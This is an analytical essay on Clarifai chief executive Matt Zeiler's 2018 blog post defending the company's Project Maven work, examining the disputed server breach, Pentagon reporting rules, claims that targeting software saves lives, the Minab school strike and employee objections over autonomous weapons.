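# "Why We're Part of Project Maven": Matt Zeiler's 2018 defense of Clarifai's Pentagon work

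## The blog post of June 2018 and the report that prompted it

"Why We're Part of Project Maven" is a blog post that Matt Zeiler, founder and chief executive of the image-recognition company Clarifai, published on 13 June 2018. In about 700 words, Zeiler defended Clarifai's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in April 2017 to apply artificial intelligence to drone video. The day before, Wired had reported a former employee's claim that someone in Russia had broken into a Clarifai server while the company was working on Maven, and that Clarifai had been slow to tell the Pentagon. A few weeks earlier Google, the best-known company on the program, had said under pressure from its staff that it would not renew its Maven contract. Zeiler's post explained why Clarifai was staying on the program.

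### Project Maven in 2017 and 2018

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created the program with a short memo dated 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to field software that would "augment or automate" the handling of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. People handled the video by watching it, noting what was in it and passing the result to whoever needed it. Work hoped to lighten the analysts' load, get more intelligence that commanders could act on, and improve military decisions. He did not mention protecting soldiers or civilians, though that could be taken as implied. The omission is relevant to Zeiler's account of the project's purpose.

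The technique was object detection, in which software marks and labels things such as people and vehicles in an image or video frame. To build a detector, people first label many example frames by hand. Developers then train a neural network on those examples until it can find the same kinds of things in new footage, and engineers fit the trained network into the systems analysts already use. In his memo, Work asked for detection, classification and alerts in 90-day sprints, with similar technology to follow in other areas of defense intelligence.

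Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven, described it at a conference in the summer of 2017. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor said the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", and that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Anyone deciding whether to join Maven could therefore already read, from the Pentagon itself, that the software had something to do with weapons and that a human would still choose the targets.

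The Pentagon needed companies for this. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the program, Kraus (2026) recounts that a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train the first demonstration model, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The team, which began with six members according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, then enlisted startups, Google and Microsoft. By the end of 2017, it had algorithms running on drone footage in Somalia. Kraus reports that during 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and its algorithms also began to process text, photographs and security-camera feeds. Maven was therefore already in use in war zones when Zeiler wrote his post.

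### Clarifai and its contract

Zeiler started Clarifai in 2013, at the end of a PhD at New York University. In an interview with University of Toronto Engineering he recalled leaving an internship at Google Brain early because his own models were getting better results than Google's, and then building new ones in his apartment. Those new models won that year's ImageNet competition, an international contest in image recognition. (Zeiler has since moved on: Nebius (2026), an AI cloud company, announced in May 2026 that he and Clarifai's core team were joining it.)

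Clarifai sold image-recognition software. Customers used it to find inappropriate images on web forums or to sort goods in online stores, according to Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*, published later in 2018. Most of the contracts were small, a few customers brought in most of the revenue, and one person who knew the company's finances said that sales were slow in 2017. The Pentagon hired Clarifai for Maven that year. Three people familiar with the project told Bloomberg that the deal was much larger than any of the company's commercial contracts. About ten people worked on it, and Zeiler offered them financial incentives and warned them that they might have to work through holidays. One former employee called the contract a lifeline, but Zeiler disputed that.

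Amy Liu, the former employee behind the Wired story, is the only source for the size of Clarifai's Maven contract, which she put at $7 million for six months. Clarifai declined to comment on the figure. Bloomberg gives the Pentagon's allocation for Maven in the 2018 fiscal year as $16 million, so Liu's figure would be more than two fifths of a full year's money. Clarifai's share may have been that large, or the $16 million may have been only part of what the program spent. Outsiders cannot check because Maven's budget is now classified.

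Clarifai was probably a subcontractor. ECS, a defense technology firm, says it has been Maven's prime integrator since 2017. In *Easy as PAI*, Poulson (2021) found in federal subcontract records that Clarifai supplied facial recognition under Maven contracts held by ECS Federal. Those records do not prove that the 2017 deal took the same form, but a different arrangement would be surprising.

Zeiler told Bloomberg that he had always seen Maven as a tryout with the Defense Department, and that government contracting could grow faster than the commercial business. That is an ordinary motive for a young company. The blog post ends with plans for expansion but does not include this motive among its reasons.

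### How the story came out

According to SC Media's *AI startup Clarifai hacked by Russian operatives during Pentagon Maven project*, Liu was an Air Force captain and had been a marketing executive at Clarifai, where she worked on Maven. In June 2018 she filed a complaint with the Defense Department alleging a security breach, and then spoke to Wired. She also sued Clarifai for wrongful dismissal. According to Bloomberg, Zeiler declined even to confirm to Wired that Clarifai was involved in Maven. Wired published its report on Tuesday 12 June, and Zeiler's post went up the next day.

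Clarifai publicly explained its military work only after someone else had disclosed it, in the same post that answered an accusation of covering up a breach. The accusation also came at a bad time for the Pentagon. Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018) pointed out that with Google leaving, Maven might have to rely on smaller companies with weaker security.

### What the post says

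Zeiler opens Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018) by confirming that the company is an active participant in Maven and saying that he wants to explain the decision and correct misinformation. He writes that Clarifai's mission is "to accelerate the progress of humanity with continually improving AI" and that the goal of its contribution to Maven is to save the lives of soldiers and civilians. After careful consideration, he says, the company found that goal "unequivocally aligned" with its mission.

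Zeiler adds that Clarifai is using the same version of its technology for Maven that any developer or business can get. He says the capabilities developed on the project also have civilian applications, such as disaster response and search and rescue. He also writes that because responsibility is one of Clarifai's core values, the company believes in putting its resources toward society's best interests, which include America's security.

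Zeiler then disputes the "recent media story", without naming Wired or Liu. He says that no security incident put customer information at risk, and that Clarifai was forthcoming with its customers about what did happen. He also says the company told staff that the project was a government initiative, told those working on it what the work was, and moved two people who wanted to leave it. Former employees remember this differently. Zeiler also defends Caroline McCaffery, the company's general counsel, who he says initiated the decision to notify customers.

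In the last part of the post, Zeiler says Clarifai expects to supply more government customers, has hired Sean Alger to run its public-sector business and is opening an office in Washington. He promises to "continually evaluate our role in all projects" but names no use of the technology that Clarifai would refuse.

Despite its title, the post is mostly a company's reply to a damaging story, with a short argument about military work at the front. Rebuttal takes up about 370 of its roughly 710 words. The moral case, from the mission to America's security, takes up about 110, fewer than Zeiler gives to the treatment of employees alone. He never says that Maven analyzes drone video, or what Clarifai's software looks for in it. A reader who hadn't seen the news would learn little about Maven except that it is "a U.S. Department of Defense AI initiative." It would be unfair to expect the care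 of an essay on the ethics of war from those 110 words, but they do contain the reasons Clarifai chose to give.

### Two accounts of the security incident

Liu's side comes from press accounts of her suit and of the documents and people that Wired consulted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Clarifai Tries to Clear Up News of Compromised Server* quotes the suit most fully, from a redacted copy that Liu gave the magazine. Clarifai's side comes from its blog post and from statements by a spokesperson.

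| | Liu's suit and Wired's report | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | On or about 7 November 2017 Clarifai discovered that someone from Russia, or using a Russian internet address, had hacked its systems | In the fall of 2017 Clarifai found an "untargeted bot" on one isolated research server |
| What was exposed | Possibly all of the company's code and much of its customer data, according to an incident report that Wired saw | No data, algorithms or code, according to a review with an independent security firm |
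| Who was told, and when | Clarifai did not tell the Pentagon for at least several weeks, according to two people who spoke to Wired | Clarifai notified customers "voluntarily" after a full assessment, and notified the relevant Pentagon team; Zeiler gives no dates |
| Why Liu left | Clarifai forced her out for insisting that it report the breach | Clarifai dismissed her for lawful, legitimate business reasons |

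The two columns contradict each other less than the tone of the dispute suggests. Both sides agree that something got onto a Clarifai server that autumn and that the Pentagon eventually heard about it. An early incident report could list everything an intruder might have reached, and a later review could find that the intruder reached none of it. Zeiler says that Clarifai notified the Defense Department but not when, so his statement is also compatible with a delay of several weeks.

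The headlines about a Russian connection went further than the evidence. SC Media wrote of "Russian operatives", but the suit, as Infosecurity Magazine quotes it, alleges only the involvement of an individual or entity that was from Russia or "running an IP address through Russia". Such an address is little help in identifying who is behind it, and a bot scanning the internet for any vulnerable server would also fit the description.

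Other allegations are harder to reconcile with Clarifai's version. According to the suit, someone at the company "accidentally" (the quotation marks are the suit's) deleted a binary file on the affected server during the investigation, destroying some of the evidence. If so, the outside firm may have had an incomplete record when it concluded that the bot accessed nothing. The suit also says that Clarifai offered Liu a choice between immediate termination and resignation with six weeks' pay, and that the pay depended on an agreement that included a promise not to disclose the hack. Neither allegation is proven, and a confidentiality term in a severance agreement is not unusual. But a term that specifically covered the hack would weaken the post's claim that Clarifai had been forthcoming.

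### Did Clarifai have to report it?

Zeiler's word "voluntarily" implies that Clarifai had no duty to tell anyone. Whether that is right depends on clause 252.204-7012 of the Pentagon's procurement rules, a standard contract term titled *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). The clause requires contractors to "rapidly report" certain cyber incidents to the Defense Department, which it defines as reporting them within 72 hours of discovery. The version in force in November 2017 came from the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016), a final rule of October 2016 that did not change the deadline.

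The duty applies only when an incident affects a "covered contractor information system" or the covered defense information on it, apart from a separate provision for logistical support that the government has designated as critical. Covered defense information is unclassified but controlled material, which can include source code, that the Pentagon supplies for a contract or that the contractor receives, develops or stores in carrying it out. A covered system is an unclassified system that processes, stores or transmits this information. Prime contractors must pass the clause on to any subcontractor whose work will involve the information, so Clarifai would not have been exempt as a subcontractor to ECS, which it probably was.

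The duty to report did not depend on whether the bot took anything, though most of the public argument was about that. The clause counts as a cyber incident any action over a network with an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or the information in it. A bot on a covered system would therefore start the 72-hour reporting period even if it never opened a file. Whether the clause applied depends on what the server was for, which is disputed. If it held Maven footage, or code that Clarifai had written for Maven and that was subject to controls, the company had three days to report. If it held neither and the intrusion went no further, the clause did not apply and "voluntarily" is accurate.

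Zeiler only partly addresses this. He writes that the research server was separate from the infrastructure that customers use, and that government customers "do not utilize Clarifai's infrastructure". Both statements seem to concern where customers run the finished software. A company trains and tests its models elsewhere, quite possibly on research servers, and Zeiler does not say where Clarifai did that work for Maven. The footage may also have been classified, in which case it belonged on other systems under other rules.

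The 2016 rule also exempts contracts that are solely for commercial off-the-shelf items, but Clarifai's work fits that exemption poorly. Although Zeiler claims to be using the same technology as any customer, he also writes of "capabilities developed here". The project occupied about ten people, whom he had warned that they might have to work through holidays, and that does not look like the purchase of a finished product. For subcontracts, the test is whether the work involves covered information, even when the item is commercial.

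If the clause did apply, Clarifai's own account would be awkward for the company. Clarifai says it notified customers after a full assessment that included an external audit, and such an audit can rarely be finished in three days. The clause also requires a contractor to preserve images of affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting, so the alleged deletion would be a separate problem. Reporting promptly would have carried little legal risk, since under the Department of Defense's rule a report is not by itself evidence of inadequate security. Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer, also advised contractors to report promptly in ClearanceJobs' *Project Maven Data Breach Alleged in Civil Suit* (2018). Quoting a parallel regulation with the same conditions, he wrote that Clarifai would be in serious trouble if the allegations were true, and left it to the Pentagon to decide whether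 they were.

If the Pentagon did decide, it did not announce the result. Liu settled with Clarifai, and later in 2018 she declined to speak to Bloomberg because the settlement forbade it. No public finding establishes whether the server held Maven material, what the intruder accessed, when the Pentagon learned of the intrusion, or why Liu lost her job. The outside firm's report might show what the intruder accessed, but Zeiler's post does not name the firm or quote the report.

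## Whether the work saves lives

Zeiler's main argument for working on Maven is that it would save the lives of soldiers and civilians. He does not explain in his post how image recognition would do that. According to Kraus, a Google engineer who opposed Maven complained that its supporters in general always say it will save lives but never really specify how.

Zeiler was more specific in 2019, in the NPR interview behind KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*. He said that Clarifai's technology would help American soldiers "accurately do their mission" and would reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more accurate. In the worst case, he said, the target might be a person, but in many cases it might be a weapons cache with nobody near it, or a bridge. He told The New York Times the same year that AI would also reduce friendly fire.

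For civilians, the argument works only if three things are true:

1. Analysts who have the software identify people and objects better than analysts working alone.
2. Misidentification causes a large share of wrongful deaths.
3. Commanders use the improvement to avoid wrong strikes, and do not simply strike more.

The claim that the work saves lives is easier to support for soldiers than for civilians. Software that spots a gunman ahead of a patrol protects the patrol even if it never prevents a wrong strike, and hitting more enemy positions may protect soldiers too. A faster campaign could therefore be safer for soldiers and worse for civilians. Zeiler's phrase "soldiers and civilians" obscures this possibility by grouping the two together.

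### Whether the software sees better than analysts

People had good reason to expect the software to help. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people watching drone video all day and still missing much of what it showed. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist with serious ethical concerns about Maven, told NPR that computer vision could be more accurate than people.

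The first version did not help. Katrina Manson describes its problems in Somalia in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software examined each frame of video separately and could recognize an object in one frame but not the next, so its labels flickered. It also detected everything in view. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. According to Kraus, the special operators disconnected it.

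Maven then sent someone who understood drone video to work alongside the analysts. That person encouraged them to try again and to adjust how detections appeared on the screen. A solid blob, for example, could hide a weapon on a person's shoulder, while an outlined box would not. Later, during a live raid, the software marked someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong, and Manson told Hendrix that the technology remained "extremely shonky" for years.

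Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, gives a much better figure for Maven's first deployment, about 80 percent accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week into combat trials. The article does not define accuracy, and the two figures may describe different sites. But both could be true even of the same footage, because a detector can make two kinds of error. It can make a false detection, by labeling something that is not there or giving an object the wrong label, or it can miss an object by leaving it unmarked.

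Suppose 100 people appear in some footage. The software applies 170 "person" labels, 80 of which correctly mark 80 different people. It has found 80 percent of the people, but 90 of its 170 labels, or 53 percent, are wrong.

The two errors also put different people in danger. A false detection might label a farmer's tool as a rifle. A missed object might be a child beside a vehicle that a crew is about to hit, or a gunman waiting for a patrol. Developers can usually reduce one error, while increasing the other, by changing how confident the software must be before it marks something. With a lower threshold, it finds more real objects but also produces more false labels. Developers can lower the threshold only so far, because analysts who see mostly wrong labels stop looking at them, as they did in Somalia.

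The software improved as Maven collected more data. Manson told Bateman that when the United States began helping Ukraine in 2022, the AI was not adapted to snow or tanks, and the team pressed its suppliers to retrain it overnight. People in the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that was passing targets to Ukraine, still did better than Maven in the one direct comparison that Manson reported, in a 2024 Bloomberg article. They correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, against about 60 percent for Maven.

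Kraus recounts that a key member of the Maven team, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human." On those figures, it can be. But Zeiler's argument requires only that people with the software do better than people without it. A detector that is worse than a person can still help if it catches what analysts overlook, such as the person in the bushes, and they reliably discard its mistakes. A proper test would give the same footage to analysts with and without the software and count both what they miss and what they wrongly identify. It is plausible that Maven makes analysts better at identification, but none of these figures comes from such a test, so this has not been established.

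### What causes wrongful deaths

Larry Lewis has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm and founded a center on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Lewis as saying that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged." Software like Clarifai's can help with false assumptions about what is in an image. Other false assumptions are about what the image means, such as who owns a car, what a building is for, or whether an old record is still correct. A crew can attack the wrong car even when the software has correctly labeled it as a car.

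The best-known case that Maven's supporters cite is the drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, during the American withdrawal. Maven had no part in it. According to Kraus, a Maven team member later wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone video had not been delayed, and blamed Google's resistance.

This argument has some merit. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, said the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. Software that marked the child might have stopped the attack. But Said also blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The crew had followed an aid worker's car for hours, believing it belonged to an Islamic State attacker, and labeling objects as "car" or "person" would not have corrected that belief.

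It is also hard to say how much Google delayed Maven. Kraus reports that Google's algorithms supported the project in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought it and stopped the work.

Friendly fire has varied causes too, and better image recognition would not have prevented a 2001 strike in Afghanistan that Manson described to Hendrix. The battery ran out in the device American forces were using to call in the strike. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own location, and the missile hit the Americans using it.

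So if misidentification includes every wrong belief about who or what is being targeted, it probably does account for many wrongful deaths. But Zeiler's argument depends on a narrower kind, in which someone looks at an image and fails to see what is in it. Neither Lewis's remark nor these cases indicate what share of wrongful deaths that kind causes.

### More accurate strikes or more strikes

The assumption about how commanders use the improvement has the least evidence behind it. Civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilian deaths per strike. Zeiler talks only about accuracy, which affects the second number. The same software can also raise the first. The figures in this example are hypothetical:

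| | Without the software | More accurate, same number of strikes | More accurate, ten times the strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Civilian deaths | 20 | 10 | 100 |

Halving the rate of civilian deaths per strike saves ten lives if the number of strikes stays the same. If the military carries out ten times as many strikes at that lower rate, five times as many civilians die, even though each strike is safer. To keep deaths from rising after a tenfold increase in strikes, the military would have to cut the rate by 90 percent.

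The Pentagon wanted more output from the start, as Work's memo and Cukor's public remarks in 2017 show. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, that Cukor also wanted to curb the mistakes in which American forces killed civilians, allies and their own troops. He gave some of the companies a book about the rescue of Yazidi women abducted by the Islamic State, because he thought better intelligence might have made an American rescue possible. Zeiler's belief that Maven was meant to save lives was therefore not simply public relations, because saving lives was one of the aims of the people running the program.

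Most of the increase in output came after Zeiler's post, as Maven expanded from labeling video to a platform for planning attacks. Cukor began working on the platform in 2018 with Palantir, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and others. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, which combines Maven's detections with other data to help develop targets. The 18th Airborne Corps started testing it for targeting in 2020. In Ukraine, the corps used it to pass on what it called "points of interest", up to 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

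The system then spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a contract covering thousands of users at five combatant commands. By September 2026, the system had more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Manson counts more than 150 data feeds and the work of more than fifty companies in it, so the kind of object detection Clarifai supplied is now one of its many parts.

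An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that adding large language models, the technology behind chatbots, raised it to 5,000. That is more than a fiftyfold increase. If strikes rose in proportion, deaths per strike would have to fall by over 98 percent to keep total deaths the same.

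These figures measure capacity, however, and a military that can hit 5,000 targets a day need not do so. In the 2026 war against Iran, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. The average for the month was a little over 400 a day. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told the Pentagon that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

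Hitting a fixed list of targets in one month instead of six does not increase the number of strikes, as supporters could point out, but the list may not be fixed, since the system can suggest targets too. Speed can also affect accuracy. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. One officer, quoted by Kraus, told Manson about approving the algorithm's conclusions "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'"

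They could also say that faster targeting deters wars or ends them sooner, which would save lives that a count of deaths per strike leaves out. Ukraine is their best example, because Maven helped a country defend itself against an invasion. Iran is a poor example. O'Connor reported that it was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the first strikes, and Feldstein thought leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory.

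### Iran and the school in Minab

Maven did much more in the Iran campaign than find objects in video. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack and with what munitions. Press accounts of the campaign do not mention Clarifai, so the campaign can be used to test Zeiler's argument about this kind of software, but not to judge how well his company's own models worked.

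On the first day, 28 February, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed there and at an adjacent pharmacy, most of them children. The intended target appears to have been a neighboring Revolutionary Guard naval base.

O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not published the results of its investigation. Central Command received the findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

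What outsiders know comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes a detailed Bloomberg investigation from September, in which officials involved in the inquiry described several failures:

- American databases still listed the site as military, although walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017 and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.
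- Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.
- Personnel used Maven to do in minutes the work of building and vetting target lists that had once taken hours. Some of them reportedly expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence, and it did not.

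Erfan's headline blames AI more than these findings justify. Defenders of the technology went to the other extreme in March. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people for the error. Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make it. The base was probably on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades. A simple internet search would have turned up the school. Computer vision could have compared old and new satellite images if a reviewer had asked for it, but nobody has established whether one did.

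Albergotti's sources were probably right about where the bad record came from, but he wrote six months before Bloomberg reported that staff had relied on Maven to catch such problems. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Even if Palantir is right, the case does not fit Zeiler's argument. Software was available that could have helped someone notice a playground. The time Maven saved went into striking more than 1,000 targets in a day, while the military had almost nobody left whose job was to check for civilians.

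Outsiders cannot tell from one terrible strike among 13,000 whether the rate of civilian deaths rose or fell. They would need a reliable count of civilian deaths across the campaign and a comparable figure for strikes planned without Maven. The Pentagon has publicized the number of targets it struck but has not released even its findings on Minab. Zeiler could still be right about accuracy, and Maven may have prevented other wrong strikes that nobody has heard about.

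A military could also choose to use the technology as Zeiler hoped. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers missed, according to Bloomberg's investigation. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company had made civilian protection part of its sales pitch by November. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them." In the 2018 post and the NPR interview, Zeiler mentions no such feature and no plan to measure whether Clarifai's work was saving lives.

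## General-purpose software and autonomous weapons

Zeiler also argues that Clarifai supplied Maven with its ordinary product, and that the work would help civilians too. He is describing dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and object detection certainly fits that description. A network that can find people in a flooded town from the air would need little change to find them on a battlefield.

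Some of Clarifai's staff worried most about a military use that Zeiler does not mention in the post, autonomous weapons.

### How close Maven was to an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The Pentagon's rules for such weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. Academics more often talk about where the human stands in the "loop" of decisions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the two vocabularies roughly as follows:

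| | What the weapon does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop ("semi-autonomous") | Attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected | Approves each attack | Anduril's Altius drone, as the company's chief executive described its use in 2023 |
| Human on the loop ("operator-supervised") | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises and can intervene | The same drone, as Anduril has marketed it |
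| No human in or on the loop ("autonomous") | Selects and attacks targets | Activates it | Israel's Harpy drone, which hunts for enemy radar |

The Altius appears twice because the difference between the first two rows can be a matter of policy. An operator who must approve each attack is in the loop. If the military drops that requirement, the same drone with the same software becomes an autonomous weapon.

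In 2018, Maven's software labeled drone video, and people decided what the labels meant and whether to attack, so it was not a weapon. The later Maven Smart System helps develop targets, but a person still approves them, so it counts as a human-in-the-loop system no matter how quickly an officer clicks "Accept". Some analysts would now regulate software like this as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system.

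Still, an autonomous weapon that attacks what it sees needs some way to recognize its targets. Liz O'Sullivan, who resigned from Clarifai over this issue in 2019, said in UNC Alumni's *Sounding an Alarm About AI* that a drone guided by computer vision would need object detection to pick out and destroy targets by itself. Maven paid companies to improve that component, though it was not itself an autonomous weapon.

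### Whether it was the same software

Zeiler's claim that Maven got the ordinary product is hard to believe if taken literally. He later told NPR that he and the Maven team "got briefed before even writing a single line of code", so they evidently did write code. Maldonado (2019), in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out*, describes Clarifai as a Maven contractor developing aerial photography and object detection tools. Sean Alger, who ran Clarifai's government business, told Bloomberg in 2018 that it had "solutions around aerial and satellite imagery". Software trained to sort goods in online stores would not recognize much in drone footage, so somebody had to retrain it.

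The claim may be accurate in a narrower sense. A company can offer every customer the same tools for training a detector, then use them to train a different detector for each. Maven would then have had the same technology as other customers but different finished software. That would also explain how Zeiler could refer to a "widely-available version" and to "capabilities developed here" in consecutive sentences.

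Suppose, though, that the software was identical. What would follow? Zeiler doesn't say, and there are two possibilities.

Zeiler may mean that a company selling the same product to everyone bears no special responsibility for what one buyer does with it. That is reasonable only if the seller doesn't know the buyer's purpose. If a stranger signs up online and uses an image-recognition service to plan a burglary, few people would blame the service. But a locksmith who sells lock picks to a customer who has just announced a burglary is partly to blame, even if every other customer gets the same picks.

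Clarifai knew who the customer was, and by Zeiler's own account the Pentagon briefed the company before work began, so it knew a good deal about the purpose. Knowing the purpose doesn't make the sale wrong, since a shop that knowingly sells rope to a mountain rescue team deserves some credit for it. But Zeiler has to defend the purpose, so his argument again depends on the claim that Maven saves lives.

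Clarifai was selective about its buyers. According to Bloomberg, pornography companies had asked it for software to classify their videos by sexual act, and it was still turning them away in 2018. The company evidently thought it could reasonably refuse to sell its technology for a purpose it disliked.

Zeiler may instead mean that withholding the software would have changed little, because the Pentagon could have got the same thing elsewhere. This argument has some merit, since Katrina Manson said in her Carnegie Endowment interview that commercial and open-source tools for picking out objects on a screen already existed when Maven began. But the Pentagon gave Clarifai an unusually large contract instead of simply downloading one of these tools, presumably because adapting them to drone video was difficult and few companies could do it well.

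This version is also hard to reconcile with Zeiler's main argument. If any competent supplier would have done the same job, Clarifai's participation saved few lives that Maven would not have saved anyway. If Clarifai's work was good enough to save additional lives, withholding it would have mattered, and Zeiler cannot also claim that Clarifai made little difference.

### O'Sullivan's letter and resignation

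O'Sullivan joined Clarifai in 2017 and led the team that collected and labeled its training data. In Nobel Women's Initiative's *I was ready to risk it all*, she recalls being nominated to work with the board on ethics oversight. She tried to limit whom Clarifai sold face recognition to and which Defense Department projects it accepted, and wanted autonomous weapons ruled out. In one respect the company seemed to be moving in her direction, since Zeiler told Bloomberg in 2018 that it had spent several months developing an ethics department. But by the start of 2019 she had concluded she could not change the company's course from within.

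On the night of 16 January, according to the NPR report carried by KQED, she sent Zeiler and the whole staff a three-page letter that she had worked on for weeks, written on behalf of a group of employees. She asked whether Clarifai's technology would be used to build weapons, whether the company would tell staff who its customers were, whether it would check what those customers did with the technology, and whether anyone cared if it was used to hurt people. She also asked whether any private company could know that its "aerial photography object recognition" would not end up in drones able to kill without a human in the loop.

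The letter asked Zeiler to commit to a series of ethical measures, including signing a pledge against autonomous weapons organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. O'Sullivan's dates for this pledge are wrong. In her March 2019 ACLU essay, *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work*, she says that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk led it in 2014, and in the Nobel Women's Initiative interview she describes a similar letter and dates it to 2012. The institute announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018, four months after Hawking died. She probably confused it with the institute's 2015 open letters, which Hawking and Musk did sign.

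The correct date matters a little for judging Zeiler because the pledge did not exist when he wrote the blog post, so he cannot have been avoiding it there. By January 2019, more than 3,100 people and 244 organizations had signed it. Signing would not obviously have required Clarifai to leave Maven. As O'Sullivan describes it, the pledge covered weapons that kill without a human in the loop, and Maven was not one. She was asking for a limit on where the work could lead, and Zeiler could have agreed to one while keeping the contract.

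Zeiler answered at a staff meeting about a week later. O'Sullivan told NPR he said that Clarifai's technology was likely to be used for weapons, "and autonomous weapons at that." In the ACLU essay, she writes that he declared himself "totally willing" to sell the government technology for autonomous weapons. The prediction in the first account is closer to the willingness in the second than it looks, because a chief executive who expects his product to be used in such weapons and declines to rule it out has in effect accepted that use. O'Sullivan resigned the day after the meeting.

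### Missiles, China and trust

Zeiler did not dispute her account when NPR asked him about it. He said Clarifai itself would not build missiles or anything similar. But he said the technology would be useful for such things, and he thought it would "make its way into autonomous weapons" through partnerships with the Defense Department and other contractors. He said countries like China were already doing this and the United States needed to step up.

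This is much franker than the blog post, and most defense suppliers could fairly say that they don't build the missile. But Clarifai is less removed from the weapon than a company that makes bolts or batteries, because a missile becomes an autonomous weapon when it can find and choose its own target, and software like Clarifai's would recognize the targets.

The argument from China is more serious. O'Sullivan herself accepted in the ACLU essay that Russia and China were working on autonomous weapons. Later events support at least the claim about Russia. In February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed a drone called the V2U that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible. A side whose drones need a pilot may lose to one whose weapons still work when their radio links are jammed.

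China's stated support for a ban on autonomous weapons was weak evidence of restraint. In 2018, Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* listed China among 26 countries that said they would support some sort of official ban. But O'Sullivan told Angwin (2021), a journalist at The Markup, that China was consistently among the countries standing in the way of a treaty, along with the United States, Russia, Australia and Israel.

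A better objection is that Zeiler's premise doesn't support so broad a conclusion. A rival's autonomous weapons give the United States a reason to counter them, which it might do with better jamming, air defenses, or autonomous weapons restricted to attacking machines. O'Sullivan's side, for instance, was not asking to ban rocket defense systems. The Chinese program therefore gives a company like Clarifai a reason to work with the Pentagon, but not to do so without asking what the Pentagon will build.

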